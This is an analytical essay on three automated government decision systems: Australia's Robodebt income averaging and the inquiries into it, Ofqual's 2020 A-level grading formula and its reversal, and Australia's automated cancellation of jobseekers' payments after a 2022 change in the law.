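On 26 February 2015 Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, told Human Services that, in her department's view, the way income was calculated could not change without legislation. The next day Mark Withnell, the Human Services manager responsible for the proposal, told two of her colleagues that a revised version would not use averaging. The Commission found that he knew this was false. He had a subordinate make cosmetic changes to the document, which now said that "this new approach will not change how income is assessed or overpayments calculated".

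The proposal's numbers made that promise implausible. Human Services could investigate fewer than 30,000 cases a year by hand, but the proposal called for about 867,000 over three years. The estimated savings of $1.2 billion depended on automatically averaging the income of everyone who did not respond. Asking how the department would check so many cases without averaging would have exposed the problem.

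Some officials at Social Services realised that averaging was still part of the plan. By the time the Cabinet committee approved the plan on 25 March, they had accepted, or at least stopped resisting, the argument that it only expanded the use of a method already used as a last resort. The 2014 advice had assessed the law correctly, but the ministers never saw it, so it had no effect on their decision.

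### A pilot that counted unanswered letters as debts

Human Services tried the new approach on about 2,600 people in 2015. Nearly 70 per cent of the reviews ended in a debt. The debts averaged $2,546, and only about two per cent of people appealed. These figures made the scheme look productive and uncontroversial.

Only 40 per cent of the people in the pilot contacted the department after the first letter, and half of those went ahead with the tax data. The department therefore used tax data that the claimant had not corrected in roughly four out of five cases. The resulting debts were counted as successes in the pilot. To test the method, the department would have had to obtain payroll records for a sample of these people and check the debts against them.

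When the department wrote up the pilot, reviewers had finished eight appeals and had changed or set aside the decision in seven. Most of the changes corrected slight miscalculations, and eight cases are too few to estimate an error rate. Still, the results suggest that the low number of appeals was a poor measure of how many debts were correct.

### The Ombudsman's 2017 report

The automated system began sending letters in large numbers in September 2016. By the end of the year, newspapers were reporting on people with debts they did not recognise, and lawyers were questioning whether averaging was legal. In January 2017, Human Services paused the scheme to make changes, and the Ombudsman opened an investigation.

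Glenn's report, published that April, described in detail how the department treated people. The department sent letters to addresses that claimants had left years before. Until 20 January 2017, the letters omitted the compliance team's telephone number. Many people saw the correct yearly income figure on the screen and confirmed it, without knowing that the system would then spread it over their fortnights on benefit. The department asked for payslips from as far back as 2010, although the tax office required people with simple affairs to keep records for only two years.

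Several of the complainants in his case studies had their debts reassessed when they produced better evidence:

| Complainant | First demand | After reassessment |
|---|---|---|
| Ms H | $5,874.53 | $0 |
| Ms C | $4,386.09 | $507.55 |
| Mr S | $3,777.43 | $0 |
| Ms G | $2,914.20 | $610.07 |
| Ms D | $2,203.24 | $332.21 |
| Ms B | $1,441.64 | $267.51 |

When the department had to look at real earnings, the six debts fell from a total of about $20,600 to about $1,700, a drop of 92 per cent. People with badly wrong debts are more likely to complain, so the same percentage would not apply to everybody.

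Despite this evidence, Glenn was satisfied that the debts were "accurate, based on the information which is available" to the department when it made the decision. By that standard, if the department had only a yearly income total, a debt was accurate as long as the averaging was done correctly. In an appendix, he explained that the legal income test applies to each fortnight, and he quoted a warning in the department's own manual that averaging over a year gives a wrong result for somebody who worked for only part of it. He did not say whether the law allowed the department to raise a debt from averaged income.

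Glenn asked how many debts were likely to be too high, but the department had done no modelling. He suggested that it test a sizeable sample, including people who had never replied, and one of his eight recommendations was to consider how to reduce the risk of recovering too much. Another was that the letters should warn people that averaged debts might be less accurate, but the department could keep using averaging.

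The report compared the new process with the old manual one, in which a similar 20 per cent of people had cleared themselves. This comparison was also weak because the old process covered only the riskiest 20,000 files. The new one had moved on to weaker cases, so the share of people who cleared themselves should have risen.

On 19 February 2017, the Ombudsman's office asked Social Services for any legal advice about averaging. Staff drafted a reply that mentioned both the 2014 advice and new advice from January 2017, which supported averaging as a last resort. The reply sent on 23 February left out the 2014 advice. The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that Wilson had probably removed it or ordered its removal.

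The Ombudsman's office then asked specifically for the earlier advice. The advice arrived on 1 March with an explanation that Human Services had since adjusted the process to meet Social Services' concerns. Human Services had made no such adjustment, and the Commission found that Wilson knew the explanation was misleading.

The draft report casts doubt on whether this deception explains the Ombudsman's conclusion. An appendix dated 10 March described exactly how averaging worked, listed its deficiencies and concluded that the legislation did not authorise it. Somebody removed the appendix before publication, and the Commission found no explanation for the removal. The misleading letter may have weakened the office's confidence in its own analysis, but the office's lawyers had seen through the letter's central claim nine days after receiving it.

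Human Services resumed the scheme and used the published report to defend it. When a tribunal member later ruled against averaging, the department's lawyers noted that the Ombudsman had not found the practice improper or unlawful. A follow-up investigation did not reopen the question. In April 2019 the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) announced "significant progress" on the eight recommendations from 2017, but progress on them did not ensure that the debts were lawful.

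### PwC's review and the report it never delivered

While the Ombudsman was investigating, Human Services hired the consultancy PwC. The department's head, Kathryn Campbell, phoned a senior partner on 31 January 2017 and said an outside organisation should review the scheme's processes. The contract, signed two weeks later, was worth $853,859 before tax. PwC's proposal described the work as an "independent review".

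Human Services and PwC settled the scope of the work over a few days in early February. The department asked PwC to remove all references to Centrelink from the proposal. It also had PwC replace "debt identification and recovery" with wording about detecting suspected fraud, and "individual debt" with "customer compliance". After a member of the PwC team circulated a newspaper article about the growing scandal, a colleague wrote that it was "critical that the scope of work is tight". Shane West, the partner in charge, later said that PwC had removed the word "debt" because the job did not include debt collection.

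The final scope did not cover whether averaging produced accurate debts or what would happen if the department used it more widely. The proposal did include a general question about the legal basis for the department's compliance rules. A determined reviewer might have found the 2014 advice by pursuing that question, but the contract called for recommendations on business processes.

PwC's team then moved into the department's offices, close to the managers whose work it was reviewing. Jason McNamara, who supervised the contract, told the National Anti-Corruption Commission that he was "buying arms, legs and brains" and had little interest in formal outputs. In March Malisa Golightly, the deputy secretary in charge of the scheme, wanted ideas for raising revenue quickly, because the department expected to miss its savings targets. PwC developed new criteria for choosing the people most likely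 to have a debt, which changed whose income the department would average but left the averaging itself unchanged.

Golightly also extensively revised PwC's presentation to the minister's office. Two days before the team gave it, she asked PwC to state clearly that an online system was still the right approach, if that was PwC's view. PwC agreed thirteen minutes later. By the end of April, West was asking a colleague how much they were "selling the message" of Golightly and how much they were presenting their own analysis.

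PwC's 106-page draft report, from the end of May, found that the policy's intent was sound but its implementation needed a redesign. It also called for a "robust revision" of the expected savings. The department had told PwC to call the document an implementation strategy, so West referred to it in an email as the "non-report". PwC completed the report but never delivered it, and neither side has any written record of why. On 5 June a Human Services official invited PwC to send its final invoice, and the department paid the full fee.

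The department had hired PwC to advise on how to make the system work, and the consultants accepted the scheme's basic method without question. If PwC had delivered the report, it would probably have led to a better-run but still unlawful scheme. When the review was announced, though, outsiders could easily have thought that a large consultancy was checking whether the debts were right.

### Tribunal rulings that changed one debt at a time

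Terry Carney, the tribunal member whose unpublished rulings were mentioned earlier, decided one case against Human Services on 8 March 2017 and another on 7 September. He found that the department had to establish that a debt existed, and that an average could not show what somebody had earned in a particular fortnight. The claimant's failure to produce payslips did not supply the missing proof.

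A ruling like this cancelled only the debt before the tribunal. To stop the practice, the department would have had to accept the reasoning, or appeal and let a higher body settle the question in public, and it did neither. The lawyers who reviewed the September ruling advised that raising debts from averages was "defensible and reasonable". They conceded that such debts were vulnerable on review, because a payslip or bank statement could easily override the average. They also warned that managers knew little about tribunal decisions that criticised the department.

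In April 2018 Carney published his argument in a law journal, and *The Guardian* reported it. The department told journalists that it "strongly refutes" any claim that it acted inconsistently with the legislation. Renee Leon, who had succeeded Campbell as head of the department, asked the chief counsel, Annette Musolino, whether they were confident of the scheme's legal basis. By Leon's account, Musolino answered that the department could rely on the best available evidence if claimants offered nothing different. Musolino accepted that she would have said something like this, and said she had believed it.

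Human Services had the legal power to obtain payroll and bank records but had decided to stop using it for most cases. After the Ombudsman's report, it agreed to use the power again in certain circumstances. For everyone else, the yearly average was the best evidence available only because the department had not looked for any other. The argument for relying on the average has some force when better evidence has disappeared.

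### The Solicitor-General and the Amato case

Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, helped two claimants finally bring the question of the scheme's legality before a higher court. Madeleine Masterton sued in the Federal Court in early 2019, but the department recalculated her debt as zero, so the court had no dispute left to decide. Deanna Amato then sued over a debt of about $2,750 from when she was a student. The government had already taken her tax refund to help pay it.

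In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, who gives the Australian government its most authoritative legal opinions, advised that aspects of the averaging process did not comply with social security law. Social Services' lawyers had given broadly the same warning in 2014. In November the government announced that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaged income. On 27 November it conceded Amato's case, and the Federal Court declared by consent that the demand against her was invalid because the averaged tax data could not establish that she owed the money.

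Because the government conceded, no judge heard and rejected a full defence of the scheme. The declaration concerned only Amato's debt, and by then the government had announced that it would stop raising debts based on averaged income alone. The earlier checks had left the department free to carry on, since it could disregard advice, wait out an inquiry and cancel an individual debt. Contesting Amato's case in open court, against the Solicitor-General's advice, would have been much harder.

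### How many people paid, and what they got back

In 2020 the government reduced to zero all debts based wholly or partly on averaging. Scott Morrison, who had authorised work on the proposal as social services minister in February 2015, was by then prime minister. He apologised for the scheme in June 2020, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024).

Later that year the government settled a class action. The New Daily (2023) put the settlement at $1.2 billion, but most of that was refunds and cancellations of debts the government had no right to claim. Compensation made up $112 million. When Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court approved the settlement in 2021, he found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least $1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. Nearly 400,000 of them had paid something. The Prime Minister of Australia's 2023 statement,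 *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, puts the number of victims at more than 500,000, a wider count.

Evidence from the Royal Commission allowed the claimants to challenge the first settlement. In September 2025 the Attorney-General, Michelle Rowland, announced a second settlement, subject to the Federal Court's approval. It would provide a further $475 million in compensation, more than four times the compensation in the first.

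### Two inquiries into who was responsible

The Royal Commission, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, heard 115 witnesses and reported in July 2023. Its report called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (quoted in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, 2023). Holmes had expected to explain how such an unreliable method became government policy, but she wrote in her preface that she was startled by the "myriad of other ways" in which the scheme had failed the public interest (reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report*, 2023).

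She referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission in a sealed chapter. That Commission published its findings in March 2026, after taking evidence from more than 40 witnesses. It found that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It cleared Campbell, Musolino, Morrison and Catherine Halbert, a senior Social Services official, of corrupt conduct.

The two inquiries agreed on much of what happened but disagreed about people's intentions. The Royal Commission concluded that Withnell had intended to mislead the Cabinet committee. The anti-corruption investigators found that he had deliberately misled his colleagues at Social Services, but thought it possible that he had by then come to believe the scheme needed no new law. If so, he did not intend to mislead ministers about its legality.

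The later investigators were also more cautious about Wilson than the Royal Commission had been. The Commission faulted her for not disclosing the 2014 advice at a first meeting with the Ombudsman's staff, and for withholding the instructions on which the advice relied. The investigators accepted neither criticism, because they thought the meeting was only meant to plan the inquiry and that Wilson, who is not a lawyer, had probably not considered whether the instructions mattered. Their finding against her concerned the misleading written answers. The Royal Commission had also found against Halbert over the department's dealings with the Ombudsman, but the investigators concluded that her conduct was not corrupt.

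These differences arose partly because the inquiries had to answer different questions. The Royal Commission examined the whole scheme, including its design and its effects on people. The anti-corruption body had to decide whether six individuals had acted dishonestly in particular events in 2015, 2017 and 2018. An official who sincerely gave wrong legal advice would fall outside its definition of corruption, however many people the mistake harmed. So its decision to clear four people is poor evidence that they did their jobs well.

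It did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution, because the law barred prosecutors from using key admissions the pair had made during the investigation. Withnell seems to have acted out of exhaustion. Witnesses said few people in the division dared to give Golightly bad news, and the investigators thought Withnell had given up insisting on integrity "in favour of a quieter life".

On this account, the scheme depended little on deliberate deception. Two officials misled others at important moments, but many more believed that averaging was an established practice and that somebody else had settled the legal question. Rules against lying to Cabinet or the Ombudsman would have dealt with the deception but left most of those beliefs in place.

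### The reforms

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, several of which address the checks that failed. It recommended that proposals to Cabinet state whether they need a change in the law and include any legal advice on this, and that departments have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman. It also recommended that the tribunal publish first-instance rulings with significant legal conclusions, and that agencies bring such rulings to the attention of their senior officials. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that by 2026 the government had carried out the recommendations on budget proposals and on dealing with the Ombudsman, so it made no recommendations of its own.

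The Royal Commission also asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, under which agencies would explain their systems in plain language and open their business rules and algorithms to independent experts. An expert with access to Robodebt's rules could have found the fault with a single example like the one above. The commission also proposed a body with the power to monitor and audit the technical workings of automated systems and their fairness to the people affected. The government began consulting on the legal framework in late 2024 but had still not finished the reform in 2026. Meanwhile, other automated systems, including the one that penalised jobseekers, had continued to run.

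## England's calculated exam grades, 2020

Most pupils in England who want to go to university take A-levels at 18, usually in three subjects. The grades run from A* to E, and U means ungraded. Universities make offers before the exams and usually require particular grades, so a pupil who misses one grade can lose their place. At 16, pupils take GCSEs, which cover a broader range of subjects.

In 2020 there were no exams, and a formula determined most grades. Like Robodebt's income averaging, it used an assumption in place of missing evidence, in this case that a class would do about as well as earlier pupils at the same school. But Ofqual designed the formula and tested it far more thoroughly than anybody had tested Robodebt. On A-level results day, Ofqual published *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), a report of more than 300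 pages that describes the formula and the tests in detail.

### What the education secretary asked for

On 18 March 2020 the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, announced that schools would close to most pupils because of the coronavirus pandemic and that the summer exams would not go ahead. Pupils would still get grades so that they could go on to university, work or further study. On 31 March he directed Ofqual to maintain standards as far as possible and to ensure that the distribution of grades "follows a similar profile to that in previous years".

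Ofqual asked schools to estimate the grade each pupil would most likely have achieved in each subject, and to rank the pupils they had given the same grade. It trusted the ranks more than the grades. In earlier research, about half of teachers' predicted grades had been right, a third too high and a sixth too low, but teachers had been fairly good at ranking their pupils. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed in 2020 said they had generally predicted how a pupil would do on a "good day".

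Taken together, teachers' grades would have raised the share of A-levels at A or above from 25.2 per cent in 2019 to 37.7 per cent in 2020. That share had changed by one percentage point the year before. Some schools had also been more generous than others, so pupils at cautious schools would have lost out. Ofqual therefore had a reason to adjust the grades even without the minister's direction. But the direction concerned the national distribution of grades, and a method can produce the right distribution while giving many pupils the wrong grade.

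### From a school's past results to a pupil's grade

Ofqual called its method the Direct Centre Performance model, "centre" being the exam boards' word for a school or college. It assumed that a school would do as well in a subject as in recent years, unless this year's pupils had done better or worse than their predecessors in earlier exams. For most A-levels, "recent years" meant 2017 to 2019. The model applied this formula to each grade:

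P = (1 − r)C + r(C + q − p)

Apart from r, every term is the percentage of pupils who get that grade or a better one:

- **C** is the school's actual past result in the subject.
- **q** is the result that this year's pupils would be expected to get, given their GCSEs and the national relationship between GCSE and A-level grades.
- **p** is the same kind of prediction for the school's past pupils.
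- **r** is the proportion of pupils whose GCSE results the exam boards could trace. It is the lower of two figures, one for this year's pupils and one for past pupils.
- **P** is the result the model sets for this year's class.

The formula simplifies to P = C + r(q − p). The school's past result, C, carries over in full, adjusted only for a change in the pupils' GCSE results. The formula does not include the teacher's predicted grades. After calculating P for each grade, the exam boards assigned grades in those proportions, following the teacher's rank order from the top.

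In an invented example, a school has a chemistry class of 20. Over the previous three years, 60 pupils took chemistry there and three of them got a U. This year's pupils have slightly better GCSEs than their predecessors, and r is 0.9.

| Grade or better | Past result (C) | Prediction for past pupils (p) | Prediction for this year (q) | Model's result (P) | Pupils out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
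| A* | 5% | 4% | 5% | 5.9% | 1 |
| A | 20% | 19% | 21% | 21.8% | 4 |
| B | 50% | 49% | 52% | 52.7% | 11 |
| C | 75% | 76% | 79% | 77.7% | 16 |
| D | 90% | 91% | 93% | 91.8% | 18 |
| E | 95% | 96% | 97% | 95.9% | 19 |

In the last row, P = 0.1 × 95 + 0.9 × (95 + 97 − 96) = 95.9 per cent. That is 19.2 pupils out of 20, which rounds to 19, so the pupil her teacher ranked twentieth gets a U. Even if the teacher had predicted a C for her and nothing lower for anyone else, she would still get the U, three grades below the prediction.

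For her to pass, this year's expected pass rate would have had to exceed that of past pupils by about 2.8 percentage points instead of one. In a final step, the exam boards also shifted the grade boundaries nationally to bring each subject's results close to a national prediction. They used an artificial scale with 100 points per grade. This pupil would have 61 points and an E would start at 100, so only a very large national shift could have raised her to an E.

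The same arithmetic limited the top grades. At a school where nobody had got an A* in three years, P for that grade had to reach 2.5 per cent before the best pupil in a class of 20 could get one. In a table Ofqual used to illustrate the national link between GCSE and A-level grades, 36.1 per cent of pupils in the top tenth at GCSE went on to get an A*. One such pupil in a class of 20 raises q by at most 36.1 ÷ 20 = 1.8 percentage points. If her classmates were like the school's earlier pupils, she could get an A* only with a favourable national shift, however good her work was.

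A school that had recently improved faced a similar problem. Ofqual considered projecting past trends forward but decided against it because such trends rarely last. In a study of GCSE results, only 0.8 per cent of schools had improved by more than the national average change two years running. This is a good reason not to predict improvement for schools in general, but the decision did not help the few that really had improved.

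### Why small classes kept their teachers' grades

A school's past results say little about the future if only four or five pupils took the subject. Ofqual therefore gave more weight to teachers' grades when numbers were small. It measured size with a harmonic mean, an average that stays low if either of two numbers is low:

H = 1 / (0.5/n₁ + 0.5/n₂)

Here n₁ is the number of pupils in 2020 and n₂ is the total over the past years. If H was below 5, pupils got their teachers' grades. Between 5 and 15, the exam boards blended the teachers' grades with the model's, and above 15 they used only the model's.

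For a class with the same number of pupils, m, every year, n₂ is 3m and H is 1.5m. A class that stayed at three pupils therefore kept its teacher's grades. In a class that stayed at eight, H was 12 and the teacher's grades had a weight of 30 per cent, which fell to zero for classes that stayed at ten or more.

Since teachers' grades were generally higher, pupils in small classes tended to benefit. Ofqual foresaw this and could have lowered everybody else's grades to keep the national total constant, but it judged that this would be unfair to pupils in larger classes and accepted some inflation instead. The effect varied widely by subject. In Latin, 72 per cent of schools had few enough pupils to keep their teachers' grades, and the share of pupils with an A or above was 19.7 percentage points higher than the national prediction. In mathematics, the figures were 9 per cent and 0.4 points.

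Private schools tend to have smaller classes, and more of them teach subjects such as Latin. The share of their A-level grades at A or above rose more than at any of the main types of state school:

| Type of school | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | Change, 2019–2020 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private | 45.8% | 43.9% | 48.6% | +4.7 |
| Comprehensive | 21.3% | 19.8% | 21.8% | +2.0 |
| Academy | 24.9% | 23.6% | 25.3% | +1.7 |
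| Selective state school | 37.5% | 36.0% | 37.2% | +1.2 |
| Sixth-form or further education college | 21.6% | 20.5% | 20.8% | +0.3 |

Ofqual pointed out that changes differ between types of school every year. Private schools also started from a much higher level. As a proportion of the 2019 level, top grades rose by 11 per cent at private schools and 10 per cent at comprehensives. But sixth-form colleges, which often teach large classes, gained almost nothing and ended up below their 2018 level, while private schools ended up well above theirs. This is the pattern one would expect from the small-class rule, which favoured private schools even though it did not refer to them.

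### Comparing eleven models

Ofqual began with a panel of experts and a public consultation, which drew more than 12,500 responses. In a second consultation, on the principles of the adjustment, 89 per cent of respondents supported its aims and 54 per cent agreed with giving statistics more weight than teachers' grades. The respondents had not seen the final formula or its results.

Ofqual and the exam boards then compared 11 models. Some used regression to predict marks or grades from pupils' earlier results. Others, including the one Ofqual chose, started from the school's past grades. The main measure was how often a model predicted the exact grade a pupil had received. For A-levels, the comparison covered biology, French, drama and religious studies.

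The models based on past grades were among the best in nearly every comparison, though two regression models came close. Practical considerations also mattered, because the exam boards had to process up to 157 qualifications in time for results day and the software for some regression models failed to reach a solution. The comparison gave Ofqual good grounds for preferring the model it chose to the other ten, but it could not show whether any of them was accurate enough to decide an individual student's grade.

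### The back-test on 2019

Ofqual tested the model by having it calculate the 2019 grades from earlier years' data. The model also needed a rank order for each class. Teachers had not produced any in 2019, so Ofqual used the order of the pupils' actual exam marks instead.

The test gave the model the correct rank order of pupils, which made the task much easier than in 2020, when teachers had to judge who would have done better than whom. When Ofqual introduced this substitute for teachers' rankings, the only limitation it mentioned was that some pupils had tied marks. In its later summary, Ofqual acknowledged that the accuracy figures assumed correct rank orders.

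Teachers' forecasts correlate with results at between 0.76 and 0.85, where 1 would be perfect, so some of the ranks in 2020 must have been wrong. Ofqual could have estimated the effect of these errors by shuffling some of the rank orders, or by using forecasts that exam boards had collected from teachers in earlier years. In two other respects, the test made the model look worse than it was, because it left out the special treatment of small classes and, for most GCSEs, used fewer years of data than the real calculation would. But for a large A-level class, the test's accuracy figures are better read as an upper limit than as an estimate.

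In 51 of the 55 A-levels tested, the model came within one grade of the real result for more than 90 per cent of pupils, when Ofqual excluded schools with fewer than ten entries. It did so for at least 99 per cent of pupils in GCSE English language, English literature and mathematics, but only 12 of the 22 GCSEs tested exceeded 90 per cent. The model predicted the exact grade much less often, for fewer than 80 per cent of pupils in every A-level. In biology, it was less accurate at schools with weaker past results.

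"Within one grade" is a lenient standard when a university place can depend on one grade. If each grade has a 90 per cent chance of meeting it, and the errors are independent, 27 per cent of pupils with three A-levels will have at least one result that is wrong by two or more grades.

Ofqual responded that ordinary exams are unreliable too. The model predicted the exact grade about as often as an examiner's marking leads to the same grade as a senior examiner's. But the two rates are not equivalent, because the model's rate depended on perfect rank orders. An examiner has also read the pupil's answers, and a pupil who disagrees with the grade can ask for a review of them.

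### The equality analyses

Ofqual checked in two analyses whether the model treated some groups worse than others. The first used the 2019 test and covered five GCSEs and three A-levels. Ofqual looked for larger errors at schools with, for example, more girls, more pupils from ethnic minorities or more pupils eligible for free school meals, a common indicator of poverty.

The effects were small. The largest was in GCSE history, where a share of white pupils on free school meals ten percentage points higher was associated with a 1.6-point overestimate of the share of pupils getting a grade 4 or above. Ofqual also used this analysis to choose between two versions of its model, and picked the one whose errors were less closely related to a school's make-up.

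This first analysis compared the predicted and actual shares of each grade at a school, regardless of which pupils got each grade. The result would have been the same if the exam boards had given the right number of A grades to the wrong pupils.

The second analysis used the real 2020 grades and did look at individual pupils. It compared different groups' results in 30 A-level subjects with their results in 2018 and 2019. Among pupils eligible for free school meals, 18.0 per cent of grades were A or above, compared with 18.1 per cent the year before. Among other pupils, the share rose from 24.2 to 25.1 per cent. The gap widened from 6.1 to 7.1 percentage points, although it had been 6.7 in 2018. At grade C and above, the gap between pupils from the poorest and richest thirds of neighbourhoods narrowed from 7.7 to 6.4 points. Ofqual concluded that there was no evidence of bias.

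The figures support that conclusion, but the analysis left out mathematics, the largest A-level, and lacked information on the pupil's background for about 16 per cent of entries. More importantly, it used the attainment gap of earlier years as its benchmark. A model that carries forward each school's past results will tend to reproduce that gap, and Ofqual had aimed to keep it unchanged.

### Privacy, outside scrutiny and appeals

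European data protection law, which still applied in Britain in 2020, restricts decisions that a computer makes alone. In its privacy impact statement, Ofqual (2020) argued that the grades were not such decisions, because teachers ranked the pupils and exam board officials reviewed the results before signing them off. It also stated that the model profiled schools rather than pupils and used no artificial intelligence, though it is debatable whether EU law would now count such a formula as AI.

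Teachers' rankings influenced the grades, but teachers finished their part before the model ran. The exam boards' review focused on whether the model was working as intended and on odd-looking results. Nobody had to look at a pupil's work and decide whether the final grade was reasonable. The statement covered the legal basis for using personal data and provided no evidence about whether the grades were right.

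Outside experts had little opportunity to examine the model before the results came out. In April 2020 the Royal Statistical Society, the professional body for statisticians, offered Ofqual two independent experts for its technical advisory group. Ofqual wanted them to sign a confidentiality agreement. The society refused because it believed the agreement would stop them from commenting publicly on the model for years. In July, Parliament's Education Committee called on Ofqual to publish the model before the results came out. Ofqual had published the general approach, but it did not release the full details until A-level results day.

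The planned appeals offered limited protection. According to the privacy statement, a school could appeal if it believed that the model "has not been applied correctly". In the invented chemistry class, the exam boards applied the model correctly, so a check on the calculation would not have helped the pupil in twentieth place show that she deserved to pass.

### Results day and the reversal

A-level results came out on 13 August. Of 718,276 grades, 39.1 per cent (about 281,000) were lower than the teacher's assessment, 58.7 per cent were the same and 2.2 per cent were higher. The model lowered about 25,000 grades by two grades or more. Ofqual emphasised that 96.4 per cent of final grades were within one grade of the teacher's, and that the share of grades at A or above had risen by 2.4 percentage points since 2019.

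The model's grades were slightly generous by the standard in the minister's direction. But pupils compared their grades with what their teachers thought of them, since they had no reason to compare themselves with the class of 2019. Many had also lost a university place.

Scotland dropped its adjusted grades two days before England's A-level results came out. That night, Education Secretary Gavin Williamson promised that pupils in England could appeal on the basis of their mock exam results. Ofqual published rules for these appeals on 15 August and withdrew them within hours. Pupils demonstrated outside the Department for Education in London and in other cities. On 17 August, Williamson and Ofqual announced that every pupil would get the teacher's grade, or the calculated grade if it was higher. The same rule applied to the GCSE results three days later. Sally Collier, the head of Ofqual,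 resigned the following week.

The reversal raised the grades of pupils whom the model had wrongly marked down, but also of many whose teachers had been too optimistic. It brought back the inflated and inconsistent grades that the model was meant to prevent. At least 37.7 per cent of A-level grades were now A or above, and pupils with strict teachers were still at a disadvantage.

### Fairness to groups and accuracy for individuals

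After abandoning the grades, Ofqual carried out further equality analyses and again found no systematic bias against poorer pupils. The evidence does not support what some early critics assumed, that the model marked down poor pupils because they were poor.

Many critics objected instead that a method can have no bias against any group and still give a large number of people the wrong result, as long as its errors are spread evenly. If the model fails one capable pupil from a poor family and passes one weak pupil from another poor family, the average for poor pupils does not change. That average doesn't help the pupil who failed. She wants to know what she did to deserve a U, but she got it because three other people got one in earlier years and her teacher ranked her last.

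Ofqual had accepted a version of this argument when it designed the model. It ruled out predicting each pupil's grade from that pupil's own GCSE results, partly because this "might be considered akin to profiling". Using the school's record instead avoided that problem, but it meant a pupil's grade could depend on the results of earlier pupils she had never met.

The best defence of the model is that every alternative was unfair to somebody. Teachers' grades favoured pupils with optimistic teachers, and they too were based on predictions about an exam that never took place. Without exam results, nobody can count how many of the 39.1 per cent were too low, whereas Robodebt's debts could be checked against payslips. The defence justifies some form of adjustment, but it is a less convincing reason for making the adjusted grade final without a way to consider the pupil's own work.

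Ofqual's *Further evaluation of summer 2020 awarding* (2020), a December summary of three studies, describes an investigation of pupils for whom the model might have been unreliable. It concluded that an appeals process after the results was "essential" so that more evidence could be considered for these pupils. The reversal came before anyone could find out whether the appeals would have worked. They would have had to be decided very quickly, because tens of thousands of pupils were waiting for a university's decision.

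The Office for Statistics Regulation reviewed the grading models of all four UK nations and reported in March 2021. It found that the teams had acted with integrity in very difficult circumstances, and that any statistical model would have struggled to win public confidence. But it thought the authorities had been too confident that a model could predict a single grade for every pupil while maintaining national standards, and had not fully explained the uncertainty in the results. It recommended more openness and wider outside scrutiny for such models. The review was about public confidence, so it did not determine which pupils had received the wrong grade.

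Roger Taylor, who chaired Ofqual, told the Education Committee in September 2020 that it had been a fundamental mistake to believe the public would ever accept grades calculated in this way. He also said that Ofqual had first advised the government to hold exams with social distancing. If he was right, the main cause of the problem was the decision to replace exams with calculated grades, which was made before any of the tests of the algorithm and was outside their scope.

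Pupils had also begun to take legal action. Curtis Parfitt-Ford, an A-level student in London, prepared a challenge with the campaign group Foxglove. He argued, among other things, that the model graded schools instead of individual pupils and that it breached data protection law. The Good Law Project, another campaign group, backed a challenge by other pupils. The reversal gave the pupils most of what they wanted before either case reached a judgment, and no court has ruled that the model was unlawful.

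## Automated penalties for Australian jobseekers, 2018–2025

Australia began automatically cancelling jobseekers' payments in July 2018. Unlike Robodebt, which was unlawful from its first averaged debt, the automatic cancellations became unlawful only in April 2022, when Parliament amended the law and nobody changed the software. This is an example of legal drift, in which software stays the same while the law it is supposed to carry out changes.

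### From a missed appointment to a cancelled benefit

Australian jobseekers have to meet "mutual obligations" in return for their benefit. They must agree to a job plan, apply for a minimum number of jobs, and attend appointments and interviews. More than two thirds of them deal with a provider, a contracted organisation that helps them find work and reports whether they have met these obligations.

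The Targeted Compliance Framework sets the penalties. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for the policy and the software. Services Australia, the successor to the Department of Human Services, pays the benefits and decides on the heaviest penalties. The Commonwealth Ombudsman describes how missed duties add up:

| Stage | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
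| Green Zone | A jobseeker who misses a duty without a valid reason gets a demerit point and enters the Warning Zone | Usually the provider |
| Warning Zone, third demerit | An interview tests whether the duties suit the person's circumstances | Provider |
| Warning Zone, fifth demerit | A second assessment sends the person either back to the Green Zone or on to the Penalty Zone | Services Australia |
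| Penalty Zone, first failure | The person loses one week's payment | Services Australia |
| Penalty Zone, second failure | The person loses two weeks' payment | Services Australia |
| Penalty Zone, third failure | The payment ends, and the person must wait four weeks and apply again | Services Australia |

A jobseeker can return to the Green Zone by meeting every requirement for six months in the Warning Zone or three months in the Penalty Zone. A provider can also suspend a payment until the person gets back in touch. Suspensions are very common and affected about 195,000 people in the last quarter of 2024. Cancellation for persistent failures is rare, but it costs a typical recipient over A$1,400.

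After a third failure in the Penalty Zone, an official at Services Australia always investigated, but only to decide whether the jobseeker had a reasonable excuse. If the official did not accept the excuse and recorded the failure, the software cancelled the payment immediately.

### One word in the law

Until the change from "must" to "may" took effect on 8 April 2022, that was the only question the official had to consider. After that, the official also had to consider whether cancellation was appropriate for the person. The government told Parliament that a penalty might have no practical effect or might be the wrong response. For example, somebody might miss a morning appointment but turn up later the same day.

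| Official's finding | Law before 8 April 2022 | Law since 8 April 2022 | What the software did throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable excuse | No cancellation | No cancellation | No cancellation |
| No reasonable excuse | Official must cancel | Official decides whether to cancel | Cancelled |

DEWR told the Ombudsman that the amendment was meant "to better reflect existing practice", so it had not planned to change its processes. DEWR's policy staff and lawyers had misunderstood each other. Services Australia nearly caught the problem. On 23 April 2021 it asked for more detail about the removal of "must" and said it was "critically important" to meet. After a meeting four days later, DEWR wrote that the bill would not change existing processes and that it understood Services Australia would not be affected. Services Australia raised no further concerns, and it could not show the Ombudsman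 how it had reached that view. The government introduced the bill a month after the meeting.

The same assumption weakened the later checks. Services Australia had a quality-checking system to find decisions that the legislation did not support, but its staff assumed that the legislation supported the automatic cancellations. DEWR tested its software before each new release, but the amendment did not lead to a test because nobody thought it required new software.

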